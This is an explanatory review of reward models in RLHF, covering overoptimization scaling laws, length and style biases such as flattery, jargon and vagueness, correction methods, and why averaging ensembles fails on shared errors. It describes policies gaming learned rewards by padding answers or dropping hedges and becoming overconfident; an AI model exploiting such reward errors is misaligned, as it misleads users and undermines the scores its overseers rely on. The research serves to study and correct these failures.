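# Reward-model ensembles and diversity constraints as defences against reward-model bias in RLHF

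## How reward models are trained, optimised and exploited

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness, which are easier to recognise than to define. Most people can pick the more helpful of two replies. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to earn high scores. The score only estimates what people prefer, however. It is too high for some answers, and training steers the language model towards those answers along with the good ones.

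RLHF became famous with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, now treats it as one part of a longer process that also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Where such a check exists, the drawbacks of a reward model may outweigh its benefits. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), reinforcement learning for the language model Mellum 2 used only prompts with a programmatic check because a reward model's noise "could dominate the gradient signal". Reward models remain in use for open-ended work because no program can check whether a reply is tactful or an essay reads well. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage for such work. It combines scores from a public reward model of 8 billion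 parameters with a linear penalty on length, which is a common way to keep long answers from being overrated.

### From human choices to a score

Much later research builds on the pipeline that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers, and then used supervised training on about 13,000 prompts to make GPT-3 imitate those answers. The resulting model is the starting point for the policy, the model that reinforcement learning will change. A frozen copy of it is the reference model, from which researchers measure how far the policy has drifted.

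Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these pairs. In the last stage, the policy answered about 31,000 prompts without human labels, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning used the scores to adjust the policy. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger.

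The link between a choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, the probability that a person prefers y₁ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where r(x,y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. The reward model itself is usually the supervised model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the answer that the person chose and y_l the one they rejected.

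The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Setting the zero point is a convenience with one reward model, but it matters more with several because each may have its own zero.

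The data are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. In a test that held out some contractors' data, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they were trained on 72% of the time and those of the others 70%. Some of the misses reflect human disagreement, but many could be real errors.

### Two ways to optimise against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference model, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no further training of the reference model, but every reply requires generating n answers.

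Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself, by raising the probability of sampled answers in proportion to their reward. Since the reward model is reliable only on text like the text it has seen, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from the reference model. The policy π then maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

Here E is the average over prompts x and over answers y drawn from the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely give. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for n = 1,000 and only about 10 for n = 60,000.

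This objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), or π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π_best. For any policy π, the objective on a given prompt works out to β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_best). The policy has no influence on log Z(x), and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_best.

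The exponential magnifies reward-model errors. If the reward model overrates an answer by an amount δ, its odds against any correctly scored answer rise by a factor of exp(δ/β). A one-point error multiplies the odds by 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for whole policies, where the gap between training on the learned score and training on the true one grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/β.

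Developers cannot compute Z(x) because there are too many possible answers, so they approximate the solution by other means. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substituted the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where Z(x) cancels. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model whose score could be averaged with others. The usual alternatives are the policy-gradient algorithms PPO and GRPO.

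*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In RLHF, PPO samples a batch of answers, scores them, and compares each score with the reward predicted by another network, the value model. Tokens that lead to better results than predicted become more likely, and the rest less likely. PPO reuses each batch for several updates and keeps these small by "clipping" the objective, so that once a token's probability has moved more than about 20% in the rewarded direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping limits how far the policy moves from the version that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty limits its total distance from the reference model.

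*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the original work), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It adds the KL penalty directly to the loss (with β = 0.04 in the original work). Subtracting the average cancels errors that raise every score in the group equally, but not errors that favour some answers over others. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, dividing by the standard deviation amplifies small scoring errors into training signals as large as those from real differences in quality.

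Best-of-n gets more reward for a given KL divergence than these algorithms, though it looks cruder. In tests on safety and summarisation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that it came close to the theoretical maximum, while PPO, GRPO and DPO fell well short.

### Overoptimization and how to measure it

If a policy is optimised against a learned score for long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is overoptimization, an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers had often seen it happen, but measuring it takes a great many human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model and treated its score as the true, or gold, reward. They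 used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold reward during training.

The gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the gain in gold reward, two curves fitted the results:

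best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning with PPO: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ for each method and each proxy. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimisation initially helps, and b is the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the policy has lost everything it gained by twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and the gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they then tested it up to n = 60,000. The PPO formula is rougher because it cannot be right at the origin, where its slope is infinite.

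Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy but did not overoptimise sooner. Surprisingly, the gold reward at a given distance from the reference model was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

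One prompt in their appendix is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was "A sponge". Out of both 100 and 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris. The proxy gave the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model gave them −0.34 and 0.48. Out of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. Single prompts do not follow the average curve, and the gold model is itself only a reward model.

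If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would select partly for noise. The gold reward would then rise by only a fraction of the proxy's gain, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)), but it would not fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall, as opposed to a levelling off, mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe the same problem as one of extrapolation. As the policy changes, the reward model has to score text further and further from its training examples. A pattern that held among those examples, such as longer answers being better, can fail on the new text.

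This design cannot detect biases that the gold and proxy models share. Both are reward models from the same GPT-3 family, and Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may keep their results from carrying over to human judges. If both models overrate long answers, the experiment counts the extra length as quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They concluded that the gain achievable with M comparisons grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence allowed to the policy. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and risks a loss. With the two larger proxies and noise-free labels, √log M predicted the gains significantly better than log M, but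 with the smallest proxy the tests could not distinguish the two. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted far worse in every setting. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody has yet checked the law on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If the law holds, more data helps only slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

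### Two defences, and two meanings of diversity

One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores, in the hope that an answer which fools one member will not fool the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) first tried this against overoptimization in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a version of the proxy-and-gold experiment with open models and, in some runs, 25% of the labels deliberately wrong. Ensembles are appealing partly because fine-tuning five copies of a small model costs far less than pretraining a larger one. But averaging can only shrink errors specific to one member, not errors that push every member's score the same way, as length bias largely does. The other defence constrains the policy and leaves the reward model's score unchanged. KL penalties, bonuses for randomness and rewards for varied answers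 limit how the policy can pursue a high score, to keep it from repeating a few answers or producing degenerate text such as endless loops of one phrase.

Researchers use "diversity" to mean unrelated things in the two defences. The members of a diverse ensemble make different errors, while a policy with diverse outputs gives different answers to the same prompt. Either can exist without the other. Five reward models with quite different errors may still train a policy that always gives the same reply, and a policy may give a hundred different replies that are all too long.

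## Why reward models favour length and other surface features

A reward model has length bias when it scores longer answers higher than their quality warrants. The bias starts as a slight preference for longer answers in the preference data, grows stronger in the reward model, and can lead the policy to write twice as much as before. People often have good reason to choose the longer of two answers, since it may cover more ground or explain a point better. But the data don't record why they chose it, so a reward model can fit many of the choices by rewarding length itself.

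### From preference data to reward model

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines the role of length at every stage of RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum StackExchange, with upvotes deciding which answer is preferred. RLCD contains 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model, one under a prompt designed to produce a better reply and the other under a prompt designed to produce a worse one. Always picking the longer answer matches the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

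Even the smallest of these preferences can change a policy greatly. Suppose every prompt had only one short and one long answer, and people chose the long one 55.7% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model would accurately represent those choices by scoring the long answer log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points, higher. Singhal and colleagues trained with a KL weight β of 0.04, and at that weight the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing the long answer by exp(0.23/0.04), or about 300. The policy would almost always write the long answer, although people would choose the short one 44% of the time.

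Real reward models also exaggerate the bias towards longer answers. Among eight answers to the same prompt, Singhal and colleagues found an average correlation between length and reward of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. To find out why, they tracked the reward model's margin on each training pair, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, over several passes through the data. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The longer answer was usually the preferred one in pairs with a large positive margin, and the shorter answer in pairs with a large negative margin, which the reward model got confidently wrong. A small set of easy pairs that length alone can predict may therefore dominate training.

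Collecting more choices from the same people would not solve this. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator's judgement depends on some of the features of an answer, and prove that, for linear rewards and sufficiently varied annotators, the features that matter to every annotator can be recovered from the data. These are the right features only if no irrelevant feature influences every annotator. If all the annotators favour long answers, their choices cannot be used to distinguish length from a genuine merit. Several reward models trained on those choices can all learn the same bias.

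### From reward model to policy

Singhal and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policies with PPO against these reward models. They used 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models to compare each trained policy with the supervised model it started from.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
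| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate of PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate of PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

"A Long Way to Go" separated the effect of length from that of other features by sorting answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bucket before and after training. On WebGPT, the within-bucket gain was 0.02 points out of a total gain of 0.82. This estimate is unreliable because PPO lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both the original and trained models. Tripling the KL penalty raised the within-bucket share of the gain to 15%, which still leaves length responsible for most of it. The share was higher on Stack, partly because its answers were already close to the length limit when training began, so the policy had little room to lengthen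 them.

The length-only reward was 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L (156 tokens for WebGPT). Training on it worked about as well as training on the learned reward on all three datasets. Simulated annotators may favour long answers, which would inflate the results of both kinds of training, but length alone did not determine their preferences. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although these answers were longer than those of the length-trained policy. Training for length must have changed the content too, which Singhal and colleagues tentatively attribute to the KL penalty.

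Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed the growth in answer length as an artefact of PPO. Singhal and colleagues tested this explanation by raising the KL penalty, discarding long outputs and rescaling the reward. These changes often shortened the answers, but the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower than with standard PPO. This suggests that the reward model is the main source of the growth.

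Scores that do not come from a preference model can have the same effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward came from a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should contain or avoid. Over training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Scores rose with length on items about what an answer should contain, but not on items about what it should avoid. The evidence is correlational, but the likely explanation is that longer answers contain more of the things the rubric rewards.

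### Other surface features

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") and pieces of bold text, all of which may raise a score without improving the answer. Counting these features cannot show that they cause the higher score, because a careful answer may have more paragraphs and also be better.

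Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, avoided this problem by comparing pairs of rewritten answers. For each query, a language model rewrote an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrote the result to remove that feature. Comparing the two rewrites keeps the side effects of rewriting from being mistaken for effects of the feature. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority view counted as the human preference. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of four reward models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same public Skywork preference dataset.

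When nothing else changed, the presence of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's, so the models clearly favoured these features and people slightly disliked them. The models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, a rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A strong preference for a surface feature is an error only to the extent that people do not share it. Both the models and people strongly preferred lists, for example, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

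The training data again contained a weaker version of some of these preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Jargon alone did not appeal to people in the rewritten pairs, but in ordinary data it often comes with real expertise, so a reward model can learn to reward the jargon instead of the expertise.

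Bharadwaj and colleagues call these biases "idiosyncratic" to mean that the features are typical of text that language models write, not that the errors are peculiar to one reward model. The errors showed up in the average over four reward models of different sizes and families. Three proprietary language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also departed from human preferences, most of all on length and vagueness, so an evaluation that relies on such judges can miss the error it is meant to detect.

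### Length bias in current reward models

Developers have since curated their preference data more carefully, and on some tests the improvement is large. The hard split of the RM-Bench benchmark pairs a plain, correct answer with a wrong one in a more elaborate style. In scores collected in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), two older Skywork reward models get 42% and 49%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2 series ranges from 55% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 94% for one with 8 billion parameters that was trained on a much larger preference set.

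Reward models did worse on answers from real conversations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, collected pairs from the public voting site Chatbot Arena in which people had rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. Five reward models agreed with the people on an average of only 33% of these pairs. One of them, a 1.7-billion-parameter model from the V2 series, scored 60% on RM-Bench's hard split but 23% here. Such pairs are hard even for a reward model that gives length its proper weight, so 33% is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary pairs, but it does show that the models' mistakes tend to favour longer or more heavily formatted answers.

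The average link between length and reward now looks modest. For the synthetic dataset *PIKA* (2025), a reward model scored five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. It ranked the longest answer first for 31% of prompts, against 20% expected by chance, and the top-ranked answers were only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers per prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward within each prompt. Its absolute value averaged 0.10 across five reward models, far below the 0.55 to 0.72 of 2023, though the prompts and policies differ.

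Length bias in reward models no longer always favours longer answers. Fein and colleagues took school maths problems and compared an incorrect answer with two correct ones, a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model based on DeBERTa preferred it more often when it was padded. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove length bias, preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a padded right one. Yet one of these newer models, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, gave higher rewards to longer answers across the varied answers of the RewardBench 2 benchmark (a rank correlation of 0.27, against 0.61 for the DeBERTa model). A reward model can therefore favour longer answers on one kind of task and penalise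 them on another. Averaging an old and a new reward model might cancel some of the error on maths, but on general prompts both favour longer answers.

A test can also miss a small preference when the candidate answers barely differ in the preferred feature. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), every reward model tested favoured the longer candidate on an ethics task, with each extra token adding between 0.07 and 0.14 to the log-odds. Five extra tokens would raise the odds by between 40% and 100%. The candidates differed in length by less than half a word on average, so the preference hardly reduced accuracy, but a policy in training can make its answers much longer.

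Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with GRPO against one of their five reward models, a Mistral model from 2024. Answers grew from 274 to 331 words, while quality, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5 on a ten-point scale, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29. A 3-billion-parameter Llama policy grew less, from 301 to 318 words, and improved slightly more, though still very little. Both increases in length were much smaller than the doubling on WebGPT.

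### Direct corrections and their costs

Singhal and colleagues tried to reduce length bias by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward during PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, training then failed to raise the reward. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the policy won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

A length penalty can also shorten answers as intended but do harm elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against a current Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens compared with no penalty. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy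 did not change. Policies trained without the penalty showed neither the loss of accuracy nor the rise in confidence, so the penalty caused both.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to connections between biases. A hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but" adds tokens, and reward models already give lower scores to hedged answers. In tests by Fein and colleagues, adding such a phrase to correct answers lowered reward-model accuracy by 22.6% on average. A length penalty further pushes the policy to drop its hedges, so optimisation shifts from one surface feature to another.

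Length bias can also be addressed by balancing the data before the reward model is trained. Singhal and colleagues removed training pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the policy wrote 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO, even though the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. On WebGPT, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing the data evidently does not guarantee that it will remove length bias.

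Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, kept all the data and split the score instead. Their reward model has two output layers, or heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of the two has to predict people's choices, while an additional loss separates them:

|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation within a training batch. Minimising this expression pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero and the length head's towards one. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. After training, the developers discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

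On a set of human-ranked conversations, the correlation between reward and length fell to −0.03, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. In a small study, eight student raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, at similar answer lengths. But the quality head still matched human preferences far more often when people had preferred the longer answer (82.4%, compared with 86.8% for an ordinary reward model) than when they had preferred the shorter one (45.4%, compared with 39.3%). A reward model can therefore show almost no correlation with length over a whole test set and still be wrong on most pairs where people preferred the shorter answer.

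Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples that contradict the bias to the training data. They had GPT-4o rewrite rejected answers to be wordier, vaguer or more flattering, and trained the reward model to rank each rewrite below the answer that people had chosen. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Most of the gain came from vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), while miscalibration on length fell by only 3.4 points. Disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the reward models had not overrated these features before and the new examples made them underrate both.

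Other methods correct a finished reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2026) trains a small model to predict reward from length, allowing for a curved relation, and uses the result to remove length's contribution. Fein and colleagues and Liu and colleagues work inside the network. A reward model's last step is usually a weighted sum of internal activations, score = w·h + b, so both methods can be understood as reducing the part of w that points in a "length direction". If p is a unit vector in that direction, removing it completely gives

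w′ = w − (w·p)p

Fein and colleagues find p by subtracting the average activations for concise correct answers from those for padded ones. Liu and colleagues use the direction that varies most closely with a learned measure of length, and limit the size of the edit so that accuracy on ordinary preference data stays within a set margin. Their edits, which also cover features such as formatting and confidence, raised agreement with people on the Chatbot Arena pairs from 33% to 51%. Simple edits do not work for every feature. Fein and colleagues could not reduce reward models' agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

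Such corrections are hard to check because pooling answers to different prompts mixes the length bias with the fact that some questions need longer answers. A policy only chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the bias that matters is the one within prompts. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published method that estimates the bias from the average reward of answers of similar length. Over all answers pooled together, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four modern reward models penalised length after the correction, and for three of them this penalty was stronger than their original bias for or against length.

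Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a bias has gone or has moved to another feature. They construct a case in which the same corrected reward model, with identical test results, improves one policy and harms another, depending only on the reference model. The remedy is to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and measure what changes in its answers, including features the correction was not meant to affect. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had done this fully. Liu and colleagues later came closer. With the edited Mistral reward model, their Qwen3 policy averaged 285 words instead of 331, its quality rating rose from 4.29 to 4.53, and flattery fell. They did not report whether the policy had become overconfident.

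## What averaging removes and what it leaves

An ensemble usually scores an answer by averaging its members' scores. How much this helps depends less on the number of members than on how much of their error they share.

### The three parts of a score

For an ensemble of J members, write the score that member j gives to answer y to prompt x as

r_j(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x,y) + u_j(x,y)

where q is the answer's true quality, c is the shared error, and u_j is the error specific to member j. The mean score is

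R(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x,y) + [u₁(x,y) + … + u_J(x,y)]/J

Averaging can reduce only the last term. If the member-specific errors are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their mean is Var(u)/J, which shrinks towards zero as the ensemble grows. The shared error stays the same regardless of the number of members.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses a version of this decomposition with one more term, a constant that each member adds to all its scores for a given prompt. This constant corresponds to the arbitrary zero point of the Bradley-Terry model. A member that adds five points to every answer's score raises every mean by the same amount, so the same answer still wins. Differences in scale do more harm. If one member's scores span 20 points and the others' span two, the mean mostly follows that member. Afrin and Shihab therefore shift and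 rescale each member's scores before averaging, using separate data to choose the adjustment.

Whether an error is shared depends on the ensemble. Suppose a pretrained model has a quirk that makes it underrate hedged answers. Five reward models fine-tuned from it may all inherit the quirk, and averaging them would leave it in place. If the five reward models came from different pretrained models instead, only one of them might have the quirk.

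### The effective number of members

Let e_j = c + u_j be the total error of member j. Suppose that every member's error has variance σ² and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the mean error ē adds up J variances and J(J−1) covariances, then divides by J²:

Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²]/J² = σ²(1/J + ρ(J−1)/J)

If the shared and member-specific errors are independent of each other, ρ is simply the shared part's fraction of the total error variance.

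Dividing σ² by this variance gives the effective number of members:

J_eff = J/(1 + (J−1)ρ)

The effective number is how many members with independent errors would give an equally precise mean. Survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1960s to allow for respondents whose answers resemble one another. With five members and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 0.6σ² and the effective number is 1.67. Adding five more members would reduce the variance only to 0.55σ². As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it.

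| Correlation ρ | 5 members | 20 members | Ceiling, 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) applies the formula to any panel of judges, human or artificial, and separates a judge's lasting biases from the random variation between one judgement and the next. Averaging twelve judges whose biases correlate at 0.9 reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would, but it cuts random variation to 29% of a single judge's. The panel's scores become much steadier while remaining almost as biased, so their steadiness is a poor reason to trust them.

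Correlations this damaging do occur. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an effective number of about 2.2 for nine language models acting as judges, with a ceiling of about 2.6.

The formula assumes that all members are equally accurate. If they are not, adding a member can make the ensemble worse even when its errors are independent of the others'. For example, averaging two models with independent errors and error variances of 1 and 4 gives an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the first model alone.

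A panel's effective number also depends on what counts as an error. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, asked 32 language models to label the logical relation between short texts, for which many human labels were available. Counting each label as right or wrong gave an effective number of 2.0 to 2.2, depending on the task. The panel did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels when it was scored on how closely its mix of labels matched the mix that people gave. On that second measure, the 32 judges reached at least 94% of the estimated ceiling for an unlimited number of similar judges.

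A higher score on a diversity measure does not guarantee a more accurate mean either. Li and colleagues construct two panels of four judges. The first consists of two pairs of identical judges, with no correlation between the pairs, and has an effective number of 2. In the second, any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, which gives an effective number of 1.6. Yet the participation ratio, a common measure of diversity, ranks the second panel higher, at 2.29 against 2. This ratio depends on the squares of the correlations, and squaring shrinks moderate correlations, whereas the error of the mean depends on the correlations themselves.

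### Length bias in two ensembles

A member's length slope is the number of points it adds to a response's score for every 100 extra words, beyond what any gain in quality justifies. A member with no length bias has a slope of zero. The table compares two ensembles of five members, assuming researchers know each member's slope.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| Length slopes of the members | 0.9, −0.3, 0.4, 0.1, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 |
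| Length slope of the mean score | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average squared slope of the members | 0.216 | 0.380 |
| Variance of the slopes across members | 0.176 | 0.020 |
| Squared slope of the mean score | 0.040 | 0.360 |

In both columns, the last row equals the average squared slope minus the variance. For any ensemble, the squared error of the mean equals the members' average squared error minus their variance. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends this result to many other ways of measuring error. In Ensemble A, the members disagree so much about length that averaging removes 81% of the squared error. In Ensemble B, it removes only 5%, because the five reward models all have slopes between 0.4 and 0.8, and their average still has a slope of 0.6.

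Adding more members of the same kind might help Ensemble A further. Its mean slope of 0.2 is about as large as its standard error, 0.21, so the average over many such members could well be zero. Ensemble B's mean slope is more than eight times its standard error, so another hundred members would only give a more precise estimate of a value near 0.6.

The difference matters once a policy trains on the score. With a KL weight β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing an answer that is 100 words longer but no better by exp(slope/0.1). This factor is 7 for Ensemble A and about 400 for Ensemble B. It would be about 8,000 for the single member of Ensemble A with a slope of 0.9, so averaging has protected the developer from an unlucky choice of reward model. Averaging offers much less protection in Ensemble B because every member has a strong bias towards length.

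### Why search makes the remaining error matter

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both select for high scores, and so partly for error. Errors that average to zero over all the answers can therefore do harm, though they would do little if a developer picked answers at random. When all the candidates are equally good, the winner is the one with the largest upward error. Arbuzov points out that the same thing happens in auctions, where it is called the winner's curse. If several bidders estimate the value of the same oil field, the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated it most.

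Afrin and Shihab put a limit on this effect for an ensemble that picks the best of K candidates. They assume that the mean error is sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with some variance v. Leaving aside constants that apply to every answer to the prompt, the ensemble then overrates its chosen answer on average by at most

√(2v · log K)

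The proof uses the fact that, for any positive λ, exp(λ · largest error) is at most the sum of exp(λ · error) over the K candidates. Under the sub-Gaussian assumption, each term in this sum averages at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms shows that the largest error averages at most (log K)/λ + λv/2. This is smallest at λ = √(2 log K/v), which gives the bound. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

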